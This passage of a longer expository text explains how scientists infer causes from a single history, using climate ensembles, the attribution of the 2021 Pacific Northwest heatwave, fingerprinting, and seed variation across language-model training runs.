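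Any of these tests would still rely on simulations to show what chance can produce. Cosmologists have good reason to trust those simulations, because the standard model fits the millions of modes in the small-scale sky. Using the model for the largest patterns assumes that the same physics applies there, and a large-scale anomaly could mean that this assumption is wrong.

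## Climate simulations of many possible histories

Climate scientists also compare one real history with simulated ones. They can get very different histories from a single model by slightly changing its starting state, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences grow quickly. Two simulations that start almost identically have unrelated weather within weeks.

Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, simulated the climate from 1920 to 2100 thirty times. Each run, or member, used the same model and the same external forcing, meaning outside influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. From 2006 onwards the forcing followed a high-emissions scenario. Nearly all the members started from the same state on 1 January 1920, except that their air temperatures differed by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. (Member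 2 instead started with ocean temperatures taken a day apart.) These air temperature differences are too small to measure, so later differences between the members are due to chance. Climate scientists call this set of runs an initial-condition large ensemble.

By 2100 the world warms by about 5 degrees in every simulation in the ensemble, with a spread of only about 0.4 degrees. Regional results vary far more. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3 degrees in one simulation and cooled by about 3 degrees in another.

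### Forced response and internal variability

The forced response is what the outside influences do to the model's climate, and it is the same in every member. Internal variability is the rest, which comes from the chaotic movements of air and ocean and differs between members. For a trend,

trend in one member = forced trend + chance departure

The chance departures tend to cancel when researchers average the members, so the ensemble mean estimates the forced trend. The spread (the standard deviation across members) estimates the size of the internal variability. The ensemble mean has some error of its own:

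standard error of the mean = spread ÷ √(number of members)

Suppose that the forced warming in some region over fifty years is 1.5 degrees and the standard deviation across ensemble members is 0.8 degrees. With 30 members, the standard error of the ensemble mean is 0.15 degrees, so the mean is probably within 0.3 degrees of the model's forced trend. But under the same greenhouse gases, about 95 per cent of the individual simulated worlds will fall between −0.1 and 3.1 degrees, and about 3 in 100 will cool. With 3,000 members the standard error would shrink to 0.015 degrees, but the range for a single world would stay the same.

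The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from the one observed record. If the region actually warmed by 2.3 degrees, a scientist using the model's spread of 0.8 degrees could say only that the forced trend was probably between 0.7 and 3.9 degrees.

A single long run can also show the spread. Kay and colleagues also ran the model for well over a thousand years with outside influences on the climate fixed as they were in 1850, and some 20-year stretches still warmed or cooled by 0.2 degrees per decade. The spread of 34-year winter trends in this control run was much the same as in the ensemble, so for that measure one long run could have replaced the thirty short ones.

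### Fifty winters in North America

Deser, Terray and Phillips (2016), in *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America*, used the same thirty members to study the winters from 1963 to 2012. Around Fairbanks, Alaska, the fifty-year trend ranged across the members from 1.8 degrees of cooling to 6.1 degrees of warming. On average across the continent, the forced trend was 1.3 times the spread. The real problem is therefore harder than the invented example, where the forced trend was 1.9 times the spread.

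One run happened to produce a warming map much like the observed one, while others were closer to the opposite pattern. Deser and colleagues conclude that a single run of a good model need not match the observed regional trends, and that a poor model may match them by luck. Climate models are usually tested by whether they reproduce recent trends, but for regional trends this test is much weaker than it looks.

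They also removed some of the chance from the observed record itself. Much of a winter's warmth depends on wind direction, which can be inferred from maps of air pressure. For each month, they searched the rest of the record for months with similar pressure maps, combined these to match the month in question, and took the corresponding temperatures as the part due to the winds. Pressure trends averaged almost zero across the ensemble, which suggests that forcing had hardly changed the winds. They therefore treated nearly all of the wind's contribution to observed warming as internal variability and subtracted it.

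| Region | Observed winter warming, 1963–2012 | With internal wind changes removed |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2.2°C | 1.4°C |
| Western Canada | 3.5°C | 1.8°C |
| Fairbanks | 2.9°C | 1.9°C |

The same adjustment narrowed the range of trends across members at Fairbanks to between 0.1 and 2.5 degrees, and brought the observed map much closer to the ensemble mean. It improves inference from a single history by measuring a source of the noise instead of only estimating how large the noise might be. But it depends on the model's result that forcing barely affects the winds. If greenhouse gases do shift the winds, the adjustment removes part of the forced warming along with the noise.

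### Checking the spread

Kay and colleagues compared the CESM ensemble with other models by taking one run from each of 38 climate models and measuring how much their winter trends differed. Those differences combine chance with differences in how the models represent the climate. In many regions, they were statistically indistinguishable from the spread within the CESM ensemble, which comes from chance alone. Conflicting projections for a region may therefore owe little to differences between the models themselves. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share parts and can share mistakes.

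This comparison assumes that CESM has as much chance variation as the real climate. McKinnon, Poppick and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption against observations in *An "Observational Large Ensemble" to Compare Observed and Modeled Temperature Trend Uncertainty*. They took North American winter temperatures from 1966 to 2015, removed the trend, and cut the remaining variation into two-year blocks. They then drew blocks at random and joined them to make 1,000 alternative histories. They kept each winter's map whole to preserve which places tend to be warm at the same time.

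Fifty-year trends varied by 32 per cent more in CESM, on average, than in the resampled histories. In the invented example, correcting an overstatement of that size would reduce the spread from 0.8 to about 0.6 degrees, and the chance of a cooling trend from 3 per cent to less than 1. McKinnon and colleagues combined the resampled variation with CESM's forced trend, and found that 54 per cent of North America had at least a 95 per cent chance of warming over the period. CESM's own members, by then 40, gave 29 per cent, or between 31 and 40 per cent after allowing for their smaller number. Warming should therefore be easier to detect in the real record than in one of the simulations. The result also weakens the comparison with the 38 models, at least over North America, because a model that overstates chance variation leads us to attribute too little of the spread between models to genuine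 disagreement.

Resampling works only if the weather in one block depends little on the weather in the block before it. McKinnon and colleagues tested their method on CESM's control run, where they knew the true spread, and its estimates were usually within about 10 per cent. They warn against using it for sea surface temperatures, which persist for much longer. A fifty-year record also contains hardly any swings that take several decades. If the real climate has slow swings that CESM lacks, the test on the control run would not have exposed this weakness.

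### The signal-to-noise paradox

If the members are fair samples of what the real world might do, their average should predict the real world about as well as it predicts one of the members. In some forecasts it predicts the real world better. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, report on a workshop about this puzzle. Most of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation, a varying difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland that largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one. Researchers measure the paradox with a ratio:

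ratio of predictable components = correlation of the ensemble mean with observations ÷ √(signal variance ÷ total variance)

The signal is the year-to-year variance of the ensemble mean, and the total variance also includes the members' scatter around that mean. The square root of the signal's share of the total is the correlation between the ensemble mean and a typical member. If the signal makes up 4 per cent of the variance, this correlation is 0.2. If the ensemble mean's correlation with what actually happened is 0.6, the ratio of the second correlation to the first is 3 when it should be about 1, which means the model simulates a real signal but makes it far too weak.

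Smith, Hermanson and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation needed to avoid unprecedented multi-decadal North Atlantic Oscillation magnitude*, find the same fault in simulations covering many decades. After correcting for it, they find that the high-emissions scenario pushes the oscillation to unprecedented levels, with more floods and storm damage. People who relied on the uncorrected simulations would not expect this. In a 2025 talk, Smith gave a ratio of 11 for one set of forecasts of the oscillation. Extracting a signal that is ten times too weak takes 100 times as many members, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number.

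A weak response to outside forcing is easy to mistake for no response. Clement, Cane and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal-to-Noise Problem in Model Simulation of Decadal Climate Modes*, report growing evidence that outside forcing influences regional climate patterns that scientists had long regarded as internal. Klavans, a co-author, showed in a talk that the average of 40 simulations explained 5 per cent of the variation in an index of Pacific temperatures, while the average of 472 explained 53 per cent. The two figures cover different periods, so the number of simulations may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result casts some doubt on the wind adjustment in North America, which relied on an average of 30 simulations to show that forcing had not affected the winds.

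The paradox is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Weisheimer and colleagues warn that the ratio is very uncertain when the signal is weak and the record is short. Most of the effect comes from a few extreme winters, and it is absent from the middle of the twentieth century. The workshop reached no agreement on a cause. Some suspect that the models' grids are too coarse, but *Signal‐to‐noise errors in free‐running atmospheric simulations and their dependence on model resolution* found that finer grids did not strengthen the predictable signals, at least over the range tested. Correcting for the paradox is reasonable where the evidence for it is strong, but multiplying a regional forecast by a large and poorly known factor could produce a false alarm.

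### What more members can't reveal

The surface of the Southern Ocean has cooled more than it did in any of the thirty CESM members. Kay and colleagues ask whether the model is wrong or thirty members are too few. If the real world were exchangeable with the members, it would show the most cooling there of the 31 histories one time in 31, or about 3 per cent. That would be fairly good evidence of an error if someone had picked the Southern Ocean in advance, but researchers compare maps of the whole planet, so the look-elsewhere effect weakens it.

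More members would help, since chance would be a poor explanation if a thousand of them also cooled too little. Kay and colleagues also had a physical reason to suspect the model, because its ocean takes up too little heat in that region.

A model error is much harder to find when the record still falls within the model's range. Suppose the true forced trend in the invented example is 1.0 degrees rather than the model's 1.5, and the region warms by 1.2, which easily fits either value. Three thousand members would still give 1.5, with a standard error of 0.015, so the estimate would be very precise but wrong by 0.5 degrees. Extra members also don't add sources of random variation that the design left out. All thirty members began with essentially the same ocean, and the deep ocean can take thousands of years to adjust, so the ensemble doesn't show how much a different starting ocean would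 have mattered.

### Thousands of machine-learned members

Neural networks that learn from past weather can now produce forecasts with a tiny fraction of the usual computation. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) made 7,424 forecasts from each day of summer 2023, the hottest on record at the time. They trained 29 networks separately from scratch and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states. They made this many forecasts because, if outcomes follow a bell curve, it takes about 7,000 to get one that is four standard deviations from the mean. An ensemble of thirty would almost never contain a heatwave that extreme. Each forecast covers only 15 days, so the ensemble gives no information about fifty-year trends.

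Newer networks simulate longer periods by learning to reproduce a climate model's output. *ArchesClimate* (Clyne, Couairon and colleagues, 2025) trained one on a French model's forecasts for the decade ahead, and found its output interchangeable with that model's for several important variables. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) compares 1,000 generated samples for each month with the original climate model's control run. These tests measure how closely a network matches the climate model it was trained on. A network that matches closely also reproduces that model's errors, and generating a million ensemble members would not remove them.

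Models that learn from observations can also have this signal-to-noise problem. GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, was trained on a reconstruction of past weather. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) found the same problem in GenCast's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation.

The spread among a network's runs may not represent the climate's internal variability at all. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes an ocean network whose five members, started from different states, differed by at most 6 millionths of a degree in their average response. The physics-based model in the same study varied by up to 0.045 degrees, several thousand times as much. Using the network's spread as a measure of chance would therefore lead to far too much confidence, so the researchers reported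 the differences between saved checkpoints of the network instead. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which introduces a fast substitute for climate models and reviews similar ones, notes that LUCIE, a network designed for ensembles of about 1,000 members, also gets its spread from saved checkpoints. Small differences between checkpoints grow through chaos into different weather, but the checkpoints may also have slightly different climates, which would mix model error into the spread.

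Mahesh and colleagues could check their ensemble's spread because weather forecasts can soon be compared with what happened. Over many forecasts, the typical error of the ensemble mean should equal the spread, and ten days ahead it roughly did. Nobody can run that check on fifty-year trends, because reliable records contain only two or three such periods, each with different forcing. A large ensemble can therefore substitute for repeated histories only if we have other reasons to trust its chance variation over decades, such as resampled observations or a good physical explanation of the slow fluctuations.

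## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave: attributing one event

A climate model can also simulate a world that people never warmed. In event attribution, researchers compare that world with the actual climate to estimate how much that warming contributed to a single disaster.

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records by several degrees in the north-western United States and western Canada. The village of Lytton set a Canadian record of 49.6°C, and British Columbia alone had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths. World Weather Attribution, an international group that analyses extreme weather soon after it happens, concluded that such a heatwave was still rare in today's climate but would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) contains the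 full analysis.

### Two probabilities

The analysis compares two probabilities. One, p1, is the chance that a given year brings heat at least this extreme in the climate of 2021. The other, p0, is the same chance in the climate of the late nineteenth century, when the world was 1.2 degrees cooler. Researchers report the comparison in two forms:

probability ratio = p1 ÷ p0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 ÷ p1

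Philip and colleagues estimate that p1 is about 1 in 1,000 and that the ratio is at least 150. If the ratio is exactly 150, p0 is 1 in 150,000 and the fraction is 0.993. They also estimate that the heatwave was about 2 degrees hotter than an equally rare heatwave would have been in the cooler climate.

The 0.993 means that for every 150 heatwaves this hot in today's climate, the cooler climate would produce about one over the same period. It does not mean that warming supplied 99.3 per cent of the heat.

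### Defining the event

Calculating either probability requires a definition of "heat this extreme". Philip and colleagues used the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. They chose the region to cover the places where most people live, leaving out the rainforest to the west and the dry country to the east. By this measure 2021 reached 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C.

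The return period (the average interval between such events, or 1 ÷ p1) depends on how the event is defined. An analysis of one weather station for each city gave return periods of 300 years for Seattle, 700 for Portland and 1,000 for Vancouver.

### A curve that moves with the climate

About seventy years of data can't show directly how often something happens in a thousand. Researchers therefore fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves that suits the largest value in each of many large batches, such as the hottest day of each year. Three numbers fix the curve. The location sets where it sits on the temperature scale, the scale sets its width, and the shape sets how its upper tail ends. If the shape is negative, the curve has a ceiling that no temperature can exceed:

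ceiling = location − scale ÷ shape

Philip and colleagues let the location rise in proportion to global temperature and kept the other two numbers constant. The region's hottest days had warmed about twice as fast as the global average. The fitted curve for 2021 gives p1, and shifting it to match a world 1.2 degrees cooler gives p0.

The shape is hard to estimate because very few summers come near the ceiling. The estimate was −0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 0. With the fitted scale of 1.7 degrees, a shape of −0.5 puts the ceiling 3.4 degrees above the location, a shape of −0.2 puts it 8.5 degrees above, and a shape of 0 means there is no ceiling.

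The probability ratio is extremely sensitive to the shape. This table uses the same scale and an event that is 1 in 1,000 today, and works out the ratio for different amounts by which warming might have moved the curve:

| Shift of the curve | Ratio if shape is −0.2 | Ratio if shape is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 degrees | 24 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 degrees | 430 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 degrees | about 1 million | 3.2 |
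| 2.5 degrees | infinite | 4.4 |

The infinite ratio arises because the ceiling in the cooler climate is below the event's temperature, which makes p0 zero. From observations alone, Philip and colleagues report a ratio of 390 in one part of their paper and 350 in another, with a confidence interval from about 3 to infinity. Their interval for the change in temperature, 1.2 to 4.8 degrees, was wide but much more useful.

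### Whether to count the heatwave itself

Nobody would have studied this region's heat in July 2021 if the heatwave had struck somewhere else. That makes it hard to know whether the fit should include the 2021 value, and Philip and colleagues tried three options:

| Treatment of 2021 | What the fitted curve implies |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | A ceiling of about 35.5°C, so 39.7°C could not happen |
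| Leave out the value, but require a ceiling above it | A return period of at least 10,000 years |
| Include it | A return period of about 1,000 years |

World Weather Attribution normally leaves the event out when it fits a curve to the temperature record. To see why, suppose 60 regions have 70-year records, and heat this extreme strikes each region once in 1,000 years on average. About four of the 60 records will contain such a heatwave. Researchers who study only those four and count the heatwave will conclude that it is a 1-in-70-year event. A fitted curve also uses the other 69 years, so its error will be smaller, but it will still make the heat look too common.

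Leaving the event out has the opposite fault, since it discards the best evidence that such heat is possible. In this case, the curve fitted without 2021 implied that the heatwave could not happen. The second option avoids that contradiction but fits the earlier years noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues chose to include 2021, but acknowledged that none of the three options was fully satisfactory. They defend the choice on the grounds that they set the region's exact boundary by population and terrain, although they looked at this part of the world because of its heat.

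They also made a rough correction for looking elsewhere, like the ones cosmologists make for anomalies in the microwave background. The heatwave covered about 1.5 per cent of the world's land, so there are some 60 areas of that size where one could have occurred. If each area has such a heatwave once in 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere on land about every 15 years, so a chance event is quite plausible.

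The other possibility is that something unusual, such as very dry soil, amplified the heat in a way that hadn't happened in earlier heatwaves. In that case the earlier years come from a different population and can't be used to estimate how probable the event was. Philip and colleagues assumed that this had not happened. The months before had been dry, but not extremely so.

### Checking and combining the models

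Climate models provide a second estimate. Philip and colleagues accepted a model only if its seasonal cycle, its map of typical yearly maximums, and its scale and shape parameters were close enough to the observed ones. Twenty-one models passed, with 224 runs in total.

For each model, Philip and colleagues took the temperature reached once in 1,000 years in the climate of 2021 and calculated how probable it was in the model's cooler climate. They did not use 39.7°C for every model because many models run too hot or too cold, which would make the comparison misleading. The 1-in-1,000-year temperatures ranged from 30 to 43°C. The ratio of the probability in the 2021 climate to that in the cooler climate ranged from 1.9 to infinity, and the change in the 1-in-1,000-year temperature ranged from 0.2 to 2.6°C.

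They averaged these results with the observations, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They replaced infinite ratios with 10,000, which lowers the combined ratio. The combined change in temperature was 2.0 degrees, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.8. They gave only a lower limit for the ratio, the 150 in their headline.

That limit is far above the observations' lower limit of about 3, so the extra confidence must come from the models. All 21 models have shapes between −0.18 and −0.29, so they all have a ceiling. But they passed only a weak test, because the observations allow any shape from −0.5 to 0. If the real tail has no ceiling, the models could agree closely and all be wrong about the ratio. The estimate of 2 degrees is much safer because it depends far less on the shape.

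### Later analyses

Several groups have since re-examined how surprising the heat was. In *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and colleagues found that the temperatures were far above the upper limits of curves fitted to earlier data. When they added 2021 to the data, the curves failed a standard test of fit at many weather stations. This could mean that the heatwave belonged to a different population from the earlier data, or that the curves were the wrong kind.

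Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* supports the second explanation. The usual method fits each station's data separately, even though a heatwave affects many stations at once. When the researchers accounted for the spatial extent of extreme events, they could anticipate 96 per cent of the temperatures recorded during the heatwave.

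How unexpected the heat was also depends on what one measures. *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* used a large ensemble from a newer version of the CESM model and found that temperatures more than 4.5 standard deviations above normal occur about once in 100,000 years. It found no sign in the historical data that the hottest extremes were warming faster than the average, which is some evidence against a new amplifying mechanism. Lucarini (2023) applied another statistical method to long simulations and also judged the heatwave an unlikely but possible result of the climate's own variability.

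*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* gives a return period of only 300 to 1,000 years for the heat in Portland, where the coastal climate skews summer temperatures towards occasional extreme heat. It presents this as contradicting World Weather Attribution's claim that the event was virtually impossible, but that claim was about a world without warming. Philip and colleagues' estimate for Portland today, 700 years, falls within the same range. The stronger part of the objection is that the new analysis found a heavy tail, meaning the temperature distribution has no upper limit. If so, the cooler climate could also have produced such heat, and the probability ratio could be closer to 3 than to 150.

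### Necessary and sufficient causes

In the Lipitor example, the probability that the drug caused one woman's diabetes was at least one half, the fraction of attributable risk, and at most 1. For the heatwave, a ratio of 150 puts the corresponding probability between 0.993 and 1.

In 2016 Hannart and colleagues brought this reasoning into climate science, using definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A cause is necessary if the event would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if adding it to a world where the event did not happen would have brought the event about. If warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have happened, then

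probability of necessity = 1 − p0 ÷ p1

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p1) ÷ (1 − p0)

For the 2021 heatwave, the probability of necessity is 0.993 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.001. Warming was almost certainly necessary but far from sufficient, because even today 999 summers in 1,000 pass without such heat. These probabilities can be quite different for a milder event. If a summer with at least one day above 30°C had a probability of 0.3 in the old climate and has 0.9 in the new one (invented figures), the probability of necessity is 0.67 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.86.

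"Warming caused the heatwave" is a good summary for a court deciding whether the deaths would have happened anyway, but it would mislead a city planner who took it to mean that heat like this happens every summer at the present level of warming.

### Taking the weather as given

The immediate cause of the heatwave was a large, slow-moving area of high pressure, often called a heat dome. In the storyline approach, researchers take such a weather pattern as given and estimate the effect of warming on the event's severity. They simulate the event from the weather conditions that preceded it, then again with the human contribution to warming removed. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues used this approach because the event lay so far beyond the curves used to estimate its probability that they had little confidence in the estimates. They found that human influence had made the heatwave about 1 degree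 hotter.

This is less than Philip and colleagues' 2 degrees, but the two figures measure different things. The storyline figure compares the same weather with and without warming, while Philip and colleagues compare equally rare heatwaves, so their figure includes any effect of warming on how often such weather occurs. Their uncertainty interval also starts at 1.2 degrees, so part of the gap may be error.

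The climate scientists Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued for asking this kind of question in 2015. Models simulate changes in winds and pressure poorly, so a study of probabilities can easily miss a real effect of warming. Scientists understand much better how warmer air and seas affect a given storm or heatwave. Critics reply that the approach leaves out whether warming made the weather pattern itself more or less common.

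A little algebra shows what each side leaves open:

probability ratio = (change in how often the pattern occurs) × (change in the chance of extreme heat when it does)

Suppose warming halves the frequency of a pattern but makes extreme heat 1.5 times as likely whenever the pattern occurs. The ratio is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so such heat has become rarer, even though a storyline study would correctly find that warming made the latest heatwave worse.

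Philip and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of June and July days in earlier years had a pressure pattern very like that of 28 June 2021, which is typical for patterns of this type. They found similar results in three separate periods between 1948 and 2020, so there is no sign of a large change in frequency. However, they couldn't rule out an effect of Arctic warming on how long such patterns persist.

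A planner deciding how many cooling centres to build needs the probability of such a heatwave, which a storyline can't provide. But a storyline is more reliable for saying how warming affected this particular heatwave, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the unobserved tail of the temperature distribution.

### Fingerprints of long-term change

Scientists explain decades of warming with a different method, called optimal fingerprinting, though they still have only one record. It is the standard method for both detection and attribution. Detection means showing that a change is larger than the climate's internal variability would produce. Attribution means working out how much each cause contributed.

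Each cause should leave its own pattern across places and decades, its fingerprint. Greenhouse gases warm nearly everywhere and increasingly over time, while a large volcanic eruption cools the world for a few years. Researchers get the fingerprints by averaging simulations that include one cause at a time, then look for the mixture of fingerprints that best matches the observations:

observations = (a × greenhouse pattern) + (b × aerosol pattern) + (c × natural pattern) + internal variability

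Aerosols are fine particles from pollution, most of which cool the climate. The multipliers a, b and c are called scaling factors. If the confidence interval for a is entirely above 0, researchers have detected the effect of greenhouse gases. If it also contains 1, the observed effect is consistent with the size the models simulate. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2 meets both conditions. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 means the effect is present but smaller than the models simulate. An interval from −0.2 to 1.4 contains 1, but it also contains 0, so researchers haven't detected the effect.

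The method is "optimal" because it gives less weight to patterns that internal variability often produces, such as those of El Niño. This weighting requires knowing how variability at each place and time is related to variability at every other. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, explains that researchers usually estimate these relationships from models' control runs, because the observed record is too short and may already contain the effects being studied.

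Even control runs are scarce. In *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, Li and Li (2026) represent North American temperatures since 1951 by 624 numbers, one for each of 48 areas in each of 13 five-year periods. These numbers have about 195,000 variances and covariances, which Li and Li had to estimate from only 151 stretches of control run, each 70 years long.

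### McKitrick's criticism

In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick attacked the statistical basis of the method, as set out in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (Allen and Tett, 1999), which most later work builds on. Allen and Tett claimed that their estimates were unbiased and as precise as possible. McKitrick objected that they left out a condition this requires, that the unexplained part of the observations must be unrelated to the fingerprints. If researchers omit a cause whose pattern resembles that of greenhouse gases, the regression will attribute its effect to the gases.

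He also rejected the usual safeguard, the residual consistency test, which checks whether the part of the observations the fingerprints don't explain looks like the variability in a control run. He argued that Allen and Tett never stated precisely what the test checks, and that a regression could pass it with badly biased scaling factors.

McKitrick (2022) also criticised a later refinement, total least squares. Fingerprints come from a limited number of simulations, so they contain noise, which biases the coefficients from ordinary regression towards zero. Total least squares corrects for this, but McKitrick argues that it usually introduces an upward bias that can be as large or larger. He accepts that it is unbiased under special conditions, but says nobody can test whether they hold.

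Statisticians who reviewed the method in reply to the 2021 criticism concluded that it withstands much of that criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and give a sound estimate of the real climate's variability. If that estimate is poor, the scaling factors are still correct on average in ordinary circumstances, but they are no longer the most precise available. The reviewers also considered the residual test valid for comparing simulated with real variability. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (2022) acknowledges McKitrick's concern about the test but still regards it as a well-motivated way to decide how many patterns of variability to include.

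The newest work supports part of McKitrick's case. Li and Li report that existing confidence intervals are often too narrow, and that in most regions the models' variability differs in size from the real climate's, so they estimate that difference instead of assuming there is none. In simulated data whose true scaling factor was 1, total least squares was off by less than 0.01 on average, so the upward bias isn't inevitable. But they generated those data to satisfy the assumptions McKitrick doubts. Their new residual test also gives false alarms about 15 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5, when they have to estimate the size of the models' variability.

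A month later, *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) concentrated on the few large patterns that account for most variability. This gave shorter, better-calibrated intervals and changed the conclusions about detection or attribution in several regions. Regional results that depend on the choice of statistical method deserve less trust than the IPCC's broader finding that human influence caused more than half of recent warming.

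A residual test cannot exclude an unknown cause that has the same fingerprint as greenhouse gases. Evidence against such a cause has to come from physics or from a measurement that the two causes would affect differently. For instance, a brighter sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the stratosphere. Fingerprinting can separate the causes of a single history only when researchers have included every important cause and those causes leave different patterns.

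## Pooling one large training run with many small ones

A developer who can afford only one run at frontier scale can usually afford dozens of much smaller runs of the same recipe. The developer can use the small runs to predict what the recipe should achieve at full scale and to estimate how far a single run tends to land from its expected result, neither of which the large run can provide. The prediction corresponds to the forced response of a climate ensemble, and the estimate to its internal variability. But all the members of a climate ensemble simulate the same planet, whereas a small language model may behave quite differently from a large one, so the developer also has to judge how well results from the small runs apply to the large one.

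### Fifty small runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built a public set of small training runs. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One run of each size already existed, and they added nine more of each with different seeds, for a total of 50. Every run used the same settings and the same text, about 300 billion tokens.

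Most results hardly depended on the seed. Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and models of every size began to give non-random answers about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step run. The researchers also measured how well each model's internal state encoded features such as parts of speech. These measures rose and levelled off similarly at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

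Models with similar scores still gave different answers. On two science tests, the chance-corrected agreement between seeds (kappa) was only about 0.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that some of the same models gave to each possible next token. Late in training the larger models grew more alike, but the smallest did not. On rare tokens, models with different seeds ended up further apart than before training. A recipe's run-to-run deviation therefore depends on the size of the model and on what the developer measures.

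Two of the 50 runs went badly wrong. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. If the two failures had occurred at random among the 50 runs, both would have been at the largest size only about 4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that such failures become more common with scale. But two failures in ten runs give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate at that size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 56 per cent.

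Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether smaller models could help to identify the bad runs. They used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs moved through the states in order, while the two bad runs fell back to earlier ones. States learned from models of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in the final scores of the 410-million-parameter runs, though two extreme scores among the ten make such a high figure easier to reach. States learned from the 14-million-parameter models explained only 18 per cent. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, by which time a developer would have used about five sixths of the budget.

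### How much the loss varies

The usual measure of pretraining is the model's loss, in nats, on text it hasn't trained on. A loss 0.01 nats lower means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1 per cent higher on average.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each way of varying the seed. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources had added, the first figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but it seems that varying either source alone is enough to make runs diverge, and that varying the other as well makes little difference.

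Other measurements are somewhat lower. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* gives 0.0027 for five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, after subtracting measurement error, and *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) gives 0.0036 for a set of small models. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation among five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model, except when the learning rate stayed constant at its highest setting and loss spikes again produced some much worse runs.

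Variation between runs also matters after pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that people usually quote.

Measurements on larger models tend to be less direct. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90 per cent trained and completed its training three times on different data. The three resulting models' average scores over ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a stand-in that needs even less compute, the fluctuation in scores among the last few checkpoints of one run.

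Both methods miss any differences that arise earlier in training. In the PolyPythias, each model agreed more and more with its own final answers during training, while its agreement with models trained from other seeds stayed at about 0.5. A developer who looked only at the last few checkpoints would see the answers stabilize and could easily conclude that another seed would have led to the same ones.

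### Combining the large run with the small ones

A hierarchical model describes the large run in three layers:

recipe's expected result = prediction from small runs + error in that prediction

model's true score = recipe's expected result + this run's deviation

measured score = model's true score + measurement error

Suppose small runs predict a score of 70 for the large run. The standard deviations are 4 for the uncertainty in this prediction, 3 for run-to-run variation and 1 for measurement error. The large run then scores 78.

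That score has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10 as evidence about the recipe, and the prediction from the small runs has a variance of 4² = 16. The shrinkage formula used for SAMSON's patients gives the large run a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 10), or about 0.62. The estimate for the recipe is therefore 70 + 0.62 × 8, or about 74.9, with a standard deviation of √(16 × 10 ÷ 26), or about 2.5.

The large run scored 8 points above the prediction. In the statistical model, about 4.9 of those points come from the recipe being better than the small runs suggested, 2.8 from luck in the run and 0.3 from measurement error. The luck is now part of the weights, so the best estimate of the trained model's true score is 77.7, and this is the figure to use when deciding whether to release it. If the developer trains again on the same recipe, the expected score is 74.9, but the new model's measured score could easily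 be 4 points higher or lower.

The answer for the recipe depends heavily on how far the developer trusts the small runs:

| Uncertainty of the small-run prediction | Weight on the large run | Estimate for the recipe | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 72.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 74.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 76.9 | 2.9 |
| No trust at all | 1 | 78.0 | 3.2 |

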